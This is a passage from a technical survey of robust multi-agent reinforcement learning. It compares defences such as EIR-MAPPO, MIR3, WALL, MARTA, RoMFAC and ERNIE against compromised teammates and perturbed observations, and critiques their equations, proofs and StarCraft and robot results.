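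The first, called *ex ante*, weights the types by their prior probabilities throughout the episode. The second, *ex interim*, weights them by the current belief about who is compromised, so a team can cooperate closely at first and stop relying on a teammate that behaves oddly. Both take the worst case over the attacker's actions but only an average over who is compromised. If only one of ten robots is indispensable, a policy can keep 90% of its value on average over single failures and still lose everything when that robot fails.

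The value of the second objective satisfies what they call a robust Harsanyi–Bellman equation. If $\bar a$ is the joint action that the team executes after any replacement, then

$$Q^i(s, \bar a, b^i) = \max_{\pi_\beta} \min_{\pi_\alpha}\; R(s, \bar a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \bar a) \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid H'^i) \sum_{\bar a'} \bar\pi(\bar a' \mid H', b', \theta)\, Q^i(s', \bar a', b'^i),$$

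where the compromised agent acts by $\pi_\alpha$ in $\bar\pi$ and the others act by $\pi_\beta$. Averages, maxima and minima cannot enlarge a difference between two candidate Q-functions, so this update is a contraction, like the planner's equation in mean-field control, and has a unique solution.

The algorithm, EIR-MAPPO, trains the cooperative policy, the adversarial policy, a critic and a belief network together. The belief network learns from the true types, which are available during training. The attacker learns faster than the team, so the team always faces something close to the worst response to its current policy. Li, Guo and colleagues prove convergence under assumptions that include the existence of a globally stable equilibrium, and they describe guarantees without restrictive assumptions as an open problem. They also show that a deterministic equilibrium need not exist, so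 a robust team may have to randomise.

As time goes to infinity, the *ex interim* policy provably does at least as well as the *ex ante* one against the worst attacker. The proof requires the belief to converge to the true type, and an attacker can prevent this. If it behaves exactly like a healthy robot until the team reaches a narrow crossing, the history up to that point contains no evidence against it. The guarantee also holds only in the limit. With γ = 0.95, a reward 100 steps away is discounted to 0.6% of its original value, so a team can lose most of its discounted return before the guarantee is of any use.

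The experiments used a small matrix game and two larger tasks with four agents each. In one, the agents gathered food on a grid. In the other, they were marines fighting three enemies in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a standard set of simulated battles. Under a worst-case attacker, EIR-MAPPO came close to the maximum reward in every task and matched an ideal version that knew the true types. Without perturbations, it performed on par with ordinary training. On average across worst-case attackers, random teammates, noisy observations and attackers trained on other teams, it beat the baselines by 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in the food task and 25.45% in StarCraft.

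One baseline used the same algorithm without beliefs about which agents were compromised. In one of its battles, the compromised marine advanced and two wounded teammates retreated as though help were coming, leaving a third exposed to enemy fire. A policy with good enough memory could in principle learn to avoid this mistake without a belief network, since it receives the same history. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence that training a separate network to identify compromised agents makes learning easier.

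### Reacting less to teammates

The method in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, called MIR3, uses no attackers in training. The attacker it defends against may control any set of agents and replace all their actions. MIR3 trains on the healthy team alone and subtracts a penalty from its reward,

$$r_t - \lambda\, I(h_t; a_t),$$

where the mutual information $I(h; a)$ measures how much an agent's history tells an observer about its next action. If an agent pushes exactly when its teammate has just pushed, which happens half the time, the mutual information is 1 bit. If it copies the teammate in 90% of cases, it is 0.53 bits, and if it ignores the teammate, it is zero. An agent that reacts less is harder to mislead.

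This is the opposite of the Bayesian method, in which an agent must react to its history to use its belief. The penalty also discourages useful reactions to an obstacle along with harmful reactions to a compromised teammate. In a StarCraft test with λ between 0 and 0.1, values up to 0.0005 improved robustness and slightly raised unperturbed performance. Both collapsed above 0.0005, the value the researchers chose for that algorithm.

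They present the penalty as a provable defence. Let $J(\pi)$ be the healthy team's reward plus its worst-case reward averaged over all sets of compromised agents, with a bonus in both parts for the policy's randomness. The claimed bound is

$$J(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t - \lambda\, I(h_t; a_t)\Big],$$

where the expectation is over the healthy team. The proof assumes that histories are uniformly distributed when averaged over all the sets, and the researchers concede that this may not hold and that the bound can be loose.

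A bigger problem is that the right-hand side does not contain the reward under attack. If rewards are never negative, the bound holds even for a team that earns nothing when attacked, because the healthy team's reward alone is at least as large as the right-hand side. If rewards can be negative, the bound can be false. Suppose a team in a one-step task earns 1 if everyone works and −100 if anyone sabotages the job, and every member's policy is to always work. Then $J = 1 - 100 = -99$, but the bound requires $J$ to be at least 1, because randomness and mutual information are both zero.

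The case for MIR3 therefore rests on its experiments, which are fairly strong. On six StarCraft tasks, with two learning algorithms and one or two attackers, it kept more reward than every baseline without reducing performance when there was no attack. The baselines did not include the Bayesian method. On the largest map, with nine marines against eight, even MIR3 agents sometimes failed to attack the same enemy.

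The largest team had ten robots, which had to gather in one place. Robots trained without a defence learned to form a tight group and wait for the rest, so when one robot was compromised and stayed away, they waited forever. In simulation, robots trained with MIR3 went after the compromised one. In a test with ten real robots in a 2 × 2 metre arena, they did not chase it, but they gathered without being misled and earned 14.29% more reward than the best baseline.

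MIR3 also adds little training time. On a four-marine task, an epoch took 0.28 seconds without a defence, 0.31 with MIR3 and 0.42 with ROM-Q. With the ten robots, the times were 0.61, 0.63 and 2.43 seconds. ROM-Q thus took 1.5 times as long as ordinary training with the marines and 4 times as long with the robots, but team size may not be the only reason for the increase, because the tasks differ.

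### Attacking the agents that help

A team that has learned to cover for one failed member can still fail when the attacker then targets the teammates who are covering. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack based on this weakness. The attack first forces a randomly chosen agent to take the action with the lowest estimated team value, then does the same to m of its teammates for the next three steps. Each episode allows a limited number of attacks.

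The algorithm chooses the teammates by computing how a single learning update in response to the first attack would change each teammate's own value estimates. It converts the old and new estimates into action probabilities and picks the m teammates whose probabilities change most. This is an indirect way to find helpers, because a deployed team does not learn during a battle. For VDN, which adds up individual values to get the team value, the published formula cannot rank the teammates because their terms cancel in the difference it uses, making every change zero. With QMIX, which combines the values more flexibly, the rule did more damage than attacking the nearest teammates.

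The timing depends on a forecast. A neural network predicts the next states, and from these the algorithm estimates how much value an attack would destroy at each of the next 20 steps. The probability of attacking now is

$$P = \frac{\exp(\Delta_t / T)}{\sum_{l=t}^{t+19} \exp(\Delta_l / T)},$$

where $\Delta_l$ is the estimated loss from an attack that starts at step l. If all 20 losses are equal, the probability is 5%. If an attack now would destroy one unit more than at any other step, it is 28% at the chosen temperature, T = 0.5.

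The defence, WALL, is ordinary cooperative training under this attack. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier result that learning converges against a fixed adversarial policy, but it does not fully cover WALL because the attack relies on the team's own value estimates, which change during training. Healthy agents have no explicit beliefs and adapt only through what they observe.

Lee and colleagues compared seven ways of training QMIX on six StarCraft maps: plain QMIX, WALL, RANDOM, RARL, RAP, ROMANCE and ERNIE. RANDOM trains with randomly replaced actions. RARL trains against an attacker fitted to the team, RAP against attackers drawn from a pool, and ROMANCE against an evolving group of attackers called EGA. ERNIE uses no separate attacker. The largest team, on the map MMM, has ten units. The table gives win rates in percent over five random seeds.

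| Attack in the test | Training | 2s3z | 3m | 3s_vs_3z | 8m | MMM | 1c3s5z | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | QMIX | 98.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 97.6 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 98.7 |
| None | RANDOM | 99.7 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| None | RARL | 97.8 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 95.5 | 90.6 | 84.0 | 92.5 |
| None | RAP | 98.8 | 95.8 | 99.5 | 94.7 | 95.5 | 84.2 | 94.7 |
| None | ERNIE | 98.2 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
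| None | ROMANCE | 96.4 | 93.6 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 96.4 | 96.5 | 97.0 |
| None | WALL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| Random | QMIX | 80.4 | 69.6 | 91.4 | 69.0 | 66.4 | 94.8 | 78.6 |
| Random | RANDOM | 90.8 | 76.4 | 97.4 | 80.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 89.4 |
| Random | RARL | 86.8 | 58.7 | 89.2 | 70.2 | 84.2 | 79.1 | 78.0 |
| Random | RAP | 91.0 | 69.2 | 97.8 | 85.0 | 86.7 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
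| Random | ERNIE | 83.2 | 65.2 | 90.2 | 76.2 | 86.0 | 95.6 | 82.7 |
| Random | ROMANCE | 90.2 | 71.6 | 99.6 | 84.8 | 86.8 | 94.0 | 87.8 |
| Random | WALL | 94.6 | 87.4 | 99.8 | 95.8 | 99.4 | 98.6 | 95.9 |
| EGA | QMIX | 54.0 | 66.5 | 72.4 | 71.2 | 70.6 | 83.0 | 69.6 |
| EGA | RANDOM | 65.3 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 87.5 | 84.4 | 84.5 | 76.9 |
| EGA | RARL | 62.6 | 74.4 | 88.4 | 78.4 | 83.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 |
| EGA | RAP | 70.4 | 84.4 | 83.8 | 86.2 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 81.5 |
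| EGA | ERNIE | 52.4 | 60.4 | 83.2 | 81.6 | 85.0 | 93.6 | 76.0 |
| EGA | ROMANCE | 79.8 | 85.8 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 87.5 |
| EGA | WALL | 88.6 | 87.0 | 98.7 | 95.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| Wolfpack | QMIX | 39.8 | 31.0 | 84.4 | 11.4 | 10.4 | 59.2 | 39.4 |
| Wolfpack | RANDOM | 60.4 | 57.4 | 91.0 | 40.4 | 63.6 | 68.4 | 63.5 |
| Wolfpack | RARL | 52.4 | 31.1 | 90.0 | 14.2 | 51.1 | 75.9 | 52.5 |
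| Wolfpack | RAP | 60.0 | 37.5 | 95.4 | 35.6 | 47.0 | 75.7 | 58.5 |
| Wolfpack | ERNIE | 43.2 | 35.4 | 94.8 | 26.4 | 26.2 | 77.0 | 50.5 |
| Wolfpack | ROMANCE | 62.4 | 34.8 | 98.6 | 28.6 | 48.8 | 81.2 | 59.1 |
| Wolfpack | WALL | 92.2 | 90.8 | 99.8 | 83.6 | 95.0 | 98.8 | 93.4 |

The last block favors WALL because it uses the kind of attack WALL trained on. In the two blocks above, which are a fairer test, WALL beat RANDOM by 6.5 points on random attacks and ROMANCE by 6.1 points on EGA attacks, although each rival had trained on that kind of attack. WALL also had the highest average win rate without an attack, so its robustness did not visibly reduce its normal performance. RARL and RAP scored 6.2 and 4.0 points lower than plain QMIX in that setting.

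The 93.4% against the Wolfpack attack is still not a worst-case result. Lee and colleagues trained the test attackers on separate random seeds, so the teams had not seen their exact behaviour before. However, the researchers do not report how the finished WALL policy performs against an attacker optimised to defeat it without following the Wolfpack rules, which is the kind of attacker used in the MIR3 tests.

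Some of the attack's strength comes from how many actions it replaces. On the map 8m, with eight marines on each side, a single attack per battle reduced plain QMIX from 97.6% to 11.4%. With m = 3, that attack replaces up to ten actions in four steps, whereas an attack on one agent at a time would replace four. But the choice of agents and steps also matters, because choosing the same number of each at random did less damage.

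Variety in training also seems to matter. RANDOM, the simplest defence, came second against the Wolfpack attack, ahead of all the methods with trained attackers, though its results varied widely between seeds on some maps. WALL worked better when the attacker chose its first victim at random than when it always chose the most harmful one. WALL did worse on 8m when m rose from 3 to 4, probably because the team then lost too often to learn from its battles.

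### Deciding when an agent fails

Training against a permanent attacker can make a team too cautious, while a random attacker causes most failures at moments when they do little harm. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces MARTA, a method in which an attacker learns when a failure matters. MARTA adds two players, a Switcher and an Adversary, to the N agents in training. At each step, the Switcher either leaves the team alone or picks one agent to fail. The Adversary then controls that agent, acting either at random or as harmfully as possible, and the healthy agents learn to respond.

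Every failure costs the Switcher an amount c, so it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + c \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{an agent fails at } t]\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the remaining team value is 10 with no failure now, 7 if robot 1 fails and 9.5 if robot 2 fails. The Switcher adds c to the value of each failure and chooses the option with the lowest total. With c = 1, the totals are 10, 8 and 10.5, so it makes robot 1 fail. With c = 4, it does nothing. As c falls to zero, it can cause a failure at every step and the team becomes cautious, so the choice of c affects how much performance the team gives up when no robot fails. In a traffic simulation, the learned Switcher caused failures mostly at intersections, entrances and exits.

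Mguni and colleagues also study replacing the cost with a fixed limit on the number of failures. This limit is a count, unlike the perturbation budget ε, which is a probability. Dynamic programming can handle the limit by including the number of remaining failures in the state. The Switcher then has to weigh the harm a failure would do now against the harm it could do later.

The learning rule moves $Q(s, a, g)$, where g is the Switcher's choice, towards

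$$\min\Big\{\mathcal{M}Q(s, a, g),\;\; R_S(s, a, g) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a', g)\Big\}.$$

The first entry is the value if the Switcher intervenes now, and the second is the value if it does not. Mguni and colleagues prove that the underlying operator is a contraction, mainly because the minimum of two numbers never changes by more than the larger of the changes in the two. A failure takes one time step, so both entries discount the next value. The proof covers tables and linear function approximation, but not the neural networks used in the experiments.

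Mguni and colleagues also claim that the game has a single minimax value, so it doesn't matter whether the team or the Switcher commits to its policy first. This depends on whether the Switcher sees the team's actions before choosing. Suppose it can make robot C or robot D fail, and two other robots each choose between two posts. The team earns 1 if C fails and both robots are at the first post, or if D fails and both are at the second. Otherwise it earns 0. If the Switcher can't see their posts, it can limit the team to 1/2 on average by picking C or D with equal probability. The two robots could guarantee that average with a shared coin toss, but if they randomise separately, as decentralised agents do, they can guarantee only 1/4. The gap disappears if the Switcher sees the chosen actions first, which is how they describe the training set-up.

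The largest reported gains in final performance are 116.7% in StarCraft, 44.6% in food gathering and 21.4% in a pursuit game. These are best cases, so they give little indication of the typical benefit. Researchers normally run these benchmarks with at most a few dozen agents.

### From ten agents to hundreds

Several steps in these methods become impractical in a large team. There are 4.4 billion possible sets of eight attackers among 64 agents. A belief about the whole set would have to cover all of them, and a Switcher that picked all eight attackers at once would have to choose among them. Picking attackers one at a time takes only eight choices, each among at most 64 agents. For testing, the Bayesian and MIR3 experiments trained a new attacker for each agent and each of five seeds, which would require 5,000 training runs for a team of 1,000.

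The idea of attacking helpers is easier to apply to a mean-field team. Ranking teammates by how much they would respond takes computation proportional to their number, and the attacker could search only the first victim's neighbours, whose local average changes most. The forecasting network would need the state distribution as input instead of every agent's observation.

The penalty on the Switcher for each failure it causes also carries over, but it has to shrink as the team grows. One agent among 1,000 barely moves the mean action, so unless that agent is at a bottleneck, the loss from its failure will rarely exceed a fixed penalty c, and the Switcher will hardly ever act. A Switcher for a large team could instead choose what share of the agents in each local state should fail.

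Beliefs would have to change in a similar way. A mean-field agent sees only an average, so it cannot tell which teammate has failed, but it could estimate ξ, the share of agents whose actions are perturbed. It would then track one number instead of $2^N$ possible sets of compromised agents. The value network of Li, Mao and colleagues already takes ξ as an input. In a small team, the agent would need many steps to estimate ξ, because the mean action also varies by chance. The estimate would also not show where the attackers are.

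MIR3 looks the easiest to scale, because it adds up one penalty per agent and never considers sets of attackers. However, it has little to penalise in a large healthy team. In the earlier example of agents that follow the crowd, about 98% of a healthy team advances at every step. With 1,000 agents, this share varies so little that the mutual information between it and an agent's action is only about 0.00002 bits. The penalty is then close to zero, although the same agents stop almost completely when a fifth of the team is compromised. Training would have to disturb the average on purpose to expose this weakness, for instance by replacing the actions of a random share of the agents. RANDOM does essentially this, which takes little computation at any team size.

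## Training mean-field policies to resist corrupted inputs

A mean-field policy takes as input the agent's own state and an average over other agents, and an attacker can falsify either one. Nie and colleagues note that most work on robust reinforcement learning deals with falsified states, with changed actions as a separate problem. The two problems overlap, because an agent that is made to see $h(s)$ instead of $s$ follows a different policy in state $s$, $\pi(\cdot \mid h(s))$. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats this as an adversarial policy.

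RoMFAC and ERNIE are two defences with versions for mean-field learners. Both predate WALL and MARTA, and both penalise a policy during training if small changes in its input cause large changes in its actions.

### A penalty that rises and falls

Zhou and Liu (2022), in *RoMFAC*, added such a penalty to mean-field actor-critic. Zhou, Liu and Zhou (2024), in *A Robust Mean-Field Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Perturbations on Agent States*, later published a journal version. Each actor minimises

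$$-J(\theta) + w \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta} \big[-\log \pi_\theta(z \mid s + \delta, \nu^i)\big],$$

where θ stands for the actor's parameters, J is the usual objective on clean states, w is the weight of the penalty, and z is the action that the actor likes best in the clean state. If the actor picks z with probability 0.8 at the worst nearby input, the bracket is 0.22. If that probability is 0.3, it is 1.20.

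Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the worst δ by taking several small steps in the direction that increases the loss and clipping the result to the allowed size. The search changes only the state and leaves the mean action $\nu^i$ at its true value, so this training does not prepare agents for a false mean action.

Besides making the policy steady, the penalty pushes the actor towards a single action in each state, because the bracket reaches zero only when the actor picks z with certainty. An actor that always gives five actions equal probability can't be misled by corrupted inputs, yet its penalty is log 5 ≈ 1.61. The push towards a single action may affect the actor's performance even when there is no attack.

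A large weight can make training unstable and a small one has no effect. Zhou and Liu first train with w = 0 until the policy is stable, and then run c loops in which the weight climbs from zero to a maximum $\bar w$. In round m, after $M_0$ rounds of ordinary training,

$$w(m) = \bar w\, \frac{\min\{(m - M_0) \bmod M_1,\ \omega M_1\}}{\omega M_1}.$$

With loops of $M_1 = 100$ rounds and ω = 0.5, the weight rises for 50 rounds, stays at its maximum for the rest of the loop and then drops back to zero. Zhou and Liu used three loops and kept η fixed. They argue that the repeated drops let agents explore new behaviour while they become more robust.

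### No policy is best in every state

Zhou and Liu define a state-adversarial stochastic game to analyse the method. An adversary shows each of M attacked agents a false state from a permitted set, but the environment's next state still depends on the true one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced the single-agent version in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* and illustrated it with an example that has three states and two actions.

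Action 1 keeps the agent in its current state and earns 1 in states 2 and 3 but nothing in state 1. Action 2 moves the agent from state 1 to state 2, from state 2 to state 3, or from state 3 to state 1, and earns 1 only in state 1. The adversary may show the agent any state, and γ = 0.99. The table gives the value from each starting state. The last row is not part of the original example.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
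|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy, no adversary | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Same policy, worst adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always action 2 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Either action with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Action 1 with probability 0.9 | 61 | 66 | 63 |

The last four policies ignore what the agent sees, so the adversary can't affect them. No policy, including these four, is best in every state. To earn 100 from state 2, the agent must take action 1 whatever the adversary shows it, but then it earns nothing from state 1.

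The same conflict can leave a team without a Nash equilibrium. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) shows that agents and adversaries have an equilibrium in each state taken alone. But an agent that can't tell two states apart can't play a different equilibrium in each, so an equilibrium that holds from every starting state may not exist. Zhou and Liu also prove this for their game.

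Han and colleagues use a weaker criterion, under which a robust agent policy maximises the worst-case value averaged over the starting states. They prove that such a policy exists when states and actions are finite. In the example, if the three starting states are equally likely, always taking action 1 averages 66.7, compared with 63.3 for the policy in the last row. If the agent always starts in state 1, the latter is far better.

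They also trained such policies with an algorithm called RMA3C, which gives every agent its own adversary network. In a task where agents must spread out over landmarks, teams trained with RMA3C scored −401 against trained adversaries, compared with −516 for M3DDPG and −538 for MADDPG. Without adversaries, MADDPG scored −389. The teams had three to six agents. RMA3C's critic takes in the full state and every agent's action, so it is still subject to the growth in joint actions that mean-field methods were designed to avoid.

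The theory is more helpful when the policy is fixed. Finding the worst false states is then an ordinary single-controller problem, and repeated Bellman updates converge to its value. Zhou and Liu infer that the worst perturbation is unique and that their action penalty therefore converges, but neither conclusion follows. Every perturbation gives a value of 50 against the policy that picks each action with probability 0.5, so the worst perturbation is not unique even though the worst value is. Convergence for a fixed policy also does not imply that training converges while the policy changes.

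Their remaining theorem justifies the penalty more directly. With the other agents' false states held fixed, attacking one more agent lowers the value by at most

$$2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\,R_{\max}\, D_{TV},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $D_{TV}$ is the largest change, in total variation distance, that the false state causes in the action distribution. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor is 762. Values lie between −20 and 20, so the bound is informative only if $D_{TV}$ stays below about 0.05.

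### RoMFAC in battle and pursuit

Zhou and Liu tested the method in a battle between two teams of 64 agents and in a pursuit of 64 prey by 32 predators. The attack used ten PGD steps and changed each coordinate of an attacked agent's input by at most 0.075. The opponents and the prey received clean inputs. The table gives average rewards over 50 test rounds, with battle win rates in brackets.

| Training | Battle, no attack | Battle, all 64 attacked | Pursuit, no attack | Pursuit, 32 attacked |
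|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean-field actor-critic | 294 (66%) | 102 (0%) | 3,674 | 1,089 |
| Fixed weight, η grows once | 295 (52%) | 266 (24%) | 3,036 | 3,015 |
| Fixed weight, η grows three times | 283 (30%) | 275 (24%) | 3,619 | 3,555 |
| Weight rises once | 298 (52%) | 275 (26%) | 3,282 | 3,172 |
| RoMFAC, weight rises three times | 320 (100%) | 308 (90%) | 3,845 | 3,714 |

Without a defence, the attacked agents struck at empty squares in battle and scattered in pursuit. Their battle reward fell roughly in proportion to the number attacked, by 44 points with 16 agents attacked, 109 with 32 and 192 with all 64.

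All four penalised versions kept most of their reward under attack, which is strong evidence that the penalty works against this attack. The evidence for raising the weight repeatedly is less clear. In battle, RoMFAC lost 12 points under attack, while the version that varied η three times lost 7. RoMFAC still scored higher under attack, mainly because it was already 38 points ahead without one. If all the loops were equally long, both three-loop versions also trained for longer than the one-loop versions, which could explain part of the difference.

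The published results also include pursuit scores for 48 and 64 attacked agents, although there are only 32 predators. These scores are close to those for 32 attacked agents. The reported spread covers only variation between test rounds, so it does not show how much results vary between training runs.

PGD is also weaker than the worst possible attack, because it looks for an input that changes the agent's current action, which may not be the input that reduces the team's later reward the most. In the single-agent setting, Zhang and colleagues found that policies trained on adversarial examples often failed under stronger attacks, including two of their own design that don't need the victim's critic. Zhou and Liu did not test RoMFAC against an attacker trained to lower the team's reward.

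### From smooth policies to bounded losses

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, give a more general form of the penalty. Their method, ERNIE, adds to each agent's training loss a multiple λ of

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \eta} D\big(\pi_\theta(o + \delta),\, \pi_\theta(o)\big),$$

the largest change in the policy within a ball of radius η around the observation o. For random policies, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For deterministic ones it is an ordinary norm. Unlike RoMFAC's penalty, this one is zero for an agent that ignores its input, however randomly it acts.

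A small penalty means that the policy is smooth near the observations seen in training. Formally, a policy is Lipschitz with constant $L_\pi$ if its action distribution moves by at most $L_\pi$ in $\ell_1$ norm per unit of change in the input. An input change of size η then moves the action distribution by at most $L_\pi \eta$. Each step can add that much to the drift in the distribution over states, which is therefore at most $t L_\pi \eta$ after t steps. With rewards between −1 and 1, adding up the loss from the drifted states and the loss from the changed actions gives

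$$|V_\pi - V_{\tilde\pi}| \le L_\pi \eta \Big[\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big] = \frac{L_\pi \eta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the policy with false inputs. The published bound is twice as large because Bukharin and colleagues round each of the two terms up to $L_\pi \eta/(1-\gamma)^2$. With γ = 0.95 and $L_\pi \eta = 0.01$, the value changes by at most 4.

They write that the result carries over to teams unchanged, since π can be the joint policy of all agents. But the constant in the bound then grows with the number of agents. If a false input shifts each of 64 agents' action distributions by 0.01, the joint distribution can shift by up to 0.64 and the bound becomes 256, although values in this problem only range from −20 to 20. A useful bound for a large team needs a further assumption, such as each agent having an influence of order 1/N.

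Smoothness could also lower performance too much. Bukharin and colleagues prove that a smooth environment has a policy within $2e/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum whose smoothness constant is $|A| \log|A|\, L_Q / e$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $L_Q$ measures how fast the Q-function changes with the state, and $e$ can be any positive number. With five actions, $L_Q = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, staying within 1 of the optimum requires $e = 0.025$, and the guaranteed constant is about 322. Under the bound above, an input change of only 0.001 could then lower the policy's value by 129. The two theorems show that good, smooth policies exist and that smooth policies are robust, but the constant guaranteed for a good policy is too large for the robustness bound to show that the same policy is also robust.

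### Letting the team move first

The attacker's δ comes from a few gradient steps, so it depends on the policy. Ordinary adversarial training ignores this and treats δ as fixed while it updates the policy. Bukharin and colleagues found that this makes training unstable. They use a Stackelberg game instead, in which a leader moves first and knows how the follower will respond. The policy is the leader, and its gradient gains a second term:

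$$\frac{dR}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial R}{\partial \delta}\,\frac{d\delta}{d\theta},$$

where R is the penalty after the attacker's last step.

For example, if a policy outputs θ times its input, then $R = (\theta\delta)^2$. At θ = 1, an attacker starting from δ = 0.1 reaches δ = 0.2 after one gradient step of size 0.5. The ordinary gradient is then 0.08. The second term adds 0.08 because a smaller θ also shortens the attacker's step.

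In a test with three agents, 50 episodes took 1.13 seconds with plain MADDPG, 1.83 with ERNIE and 3.25 with M3DDPG.

The main experiments used four traffic lights on a 2 × 2 grid. With COMA as the learning algorithm, ERNIE scored −78 in the training environment, ERNIE without the Stackelberg term −83, and plain COMA −94. Under strong observation noise, the scores were −102, −101 and −113, respectively. The Stackelberg term therefore helped in the training environment but made no clear difference under strong noise. Strong noise lowered ERNIE's score by 24 points and plain COMA's by 19, and ERNIE stayed ahead because it had started higher. Under weak noise, ERNIE lost 8 points and plain COMA lost 14.

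ERNIE gave mixed results when the road network changed. Bukharin and colleagues copied the four trained traffic lights onto a 6 × 6 grid. ERNIE improved the score from −321 to −153 with QCOMBO, another learning algorithm, but did slightly worse than no defence with COMA (−337 against −331).

Researchers still use ERNIE as a standard baseline, for instance in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), although it won only about half its battles against the Wolfpack attack in the comparison by Lee and colleagues. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) lists regularisation among the empirical defences rather than the certified ones, which have a proven minimum performance. ERNIE's theory doesn't make it a certified defence, because nobody can compute the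 bound without the network's true Lipschitz constant. A small penalty in training doesn't establish that constant, since gradient steps may miss the worst δ.

### Malicious actions

Bukharin and colleagues also propose a penalty for teammates that act maliciously, and call this version ERNIE-A. It applies to the team's learned Q-function:

$$\max_{a'}\ \big(Q(s, a) - Q(s, a')\big)^2,$$

where the joint action a′ may differ from a for at most K agents. The aim is a Q-function, and through it a policy, that does not depend heavily on any few agents.

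The search is greedy. It tries every action of every agent, keeps the single change that affects Q most, and repeats this K times. For 64 agents with five actions each and K = 8, that takes 2,560 evaluations, whereas checking every combination of eight changes would take about $3 \times 10^{14}$. But in the threshold team of ten, where the reward disappears only when three agents idle, no single change affects Q, so the search never makes a first change and returns a penalty of zero, even with K = 3.

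A more basic problem is that flattening the learned Q-function doesn't reduce the harm a corrupted action can do. If one robot can block the only crossing, the true Q-function depends strongly on that robot's action, and a critic trained to show little dependence will underestimate the danger. The penalty can still help if it stops healthy agents from overreacting to a teammate's odd move. But it also covers changes to an agent's own action, so a large weight makes the critic give good and bad actions similar values.

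In the traffic test, an adversary changed the action of one randomly chosen light 3% or 5% of the time, and ERNIE-A kept a higher reward than both baselines. With four lights, the adversary changed only about 1% of all actions. The test used K = 1 and did not include a light that the adversary controlled permanently.

### Corrupted averages

In the mean-field version, the attacker's target is the average itself. Bukharin and colleagues write the agent's Q-function with the state distribution μ and the neighbours' mean action as inputs, and penalise

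$$\max_{W(\mu', \mu) \le \eta}\ \sum_a \big(Q(s, \mu', a) - Q(s, \mu, a)\big)^2.$$

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement that turns one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the robots by one square gives a distance of 0.1, and moving them by five squares gives 0.5. The $\ell_1$ norm of the difference is 0.2 in both cases. The Wasserstein distance suits sensor errors, which usually put an agent near its true position. It suits hacked robots less well, because they can report a position on the far side of the arena, and one such report adds as much to the distance as many small errors.

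The limit on W is hard to enforce directly, so they subtract $\lambda_W W(\mu', \mu)$ from the sum instead and approximate the distance iteratively. This penalty can lead to a very different disturbance than the limit would. Suppose there is one action, and Q changes by x when the attacker moves the distribution by a distance x, up to 1. The attacker then maximises $x^2 - \lambda_W x$. With $\lambda_W = 0.5$ the best choice is x = 1, the largest possible disturbance, and with $\lambda_W = 2$ it is x = 0. A limit of 0.1 on W would make x = 0.1 the best choice, but no value of $\lambda_W$ does. In practice, the number and size of the gradient steps may determine how large the disturbance becomes.

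The tests used the landmark task with teams of various sizes, up to 30 agents, and increasing observation noise. ERNIE achieved higher reward than mean-field MADDPG and M3DDPG, and its reward fell more slowly as noise increased. Bukharin and colleagues report these results only as curves. The tests cover noisy observations in moderately sized teams and don't show how ERNIE performs when teammates are compromised.

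The same penalty could also protect against perturbations of the mean action, but for simplicity Bukharin and colleagues apply it only to the state distribution. If any two different actions are one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance between mean actions is half the $\ell_1$ distance. In a large team, perturbing a share ξ of the actions can then directly move the mean action by at most ξ, so ξ is a natural limit on the size of the perturbations used in training. Neither RoMFAC nor the tested version of ERNIE trains against perturbations of the mean action.

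### The limit of smoothness

Smoothness can prevent the worst indirect damage. In the earlier example of a team that follows the crowd, compromising 20% of the agents reduced the share that advances from 98% to 2%. Under a smoother policy, each healthy agent advances with probability $1/(1+e^{-2-2x})$, where x is still the share that advanced in the previous step. This probability changes by at most 0.21 per unit of x, compared with 2 before. Without an attack, 98% of the team still advances, and with 20% of the agents compromised, 78% does.

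More generally, let ℓ be the largest change in a healthy agent's probability of advancing per unit of x. If the share is off by $\Delta_t$ at one step, it is off by at most $\xi + (1-\xi)\ell\,\Delta_t$ at the next. If $(1-\xi)\ell < 1$, the long-run error is at most

$$\frac{\xi}{1 - (1-\xi)\ell}.$$

For the smoother policy, this is 0.24, close to the actual drop of 0.20. For the original policy, $(1-\xi)\ell$ is 1.6, and the errors can compound.

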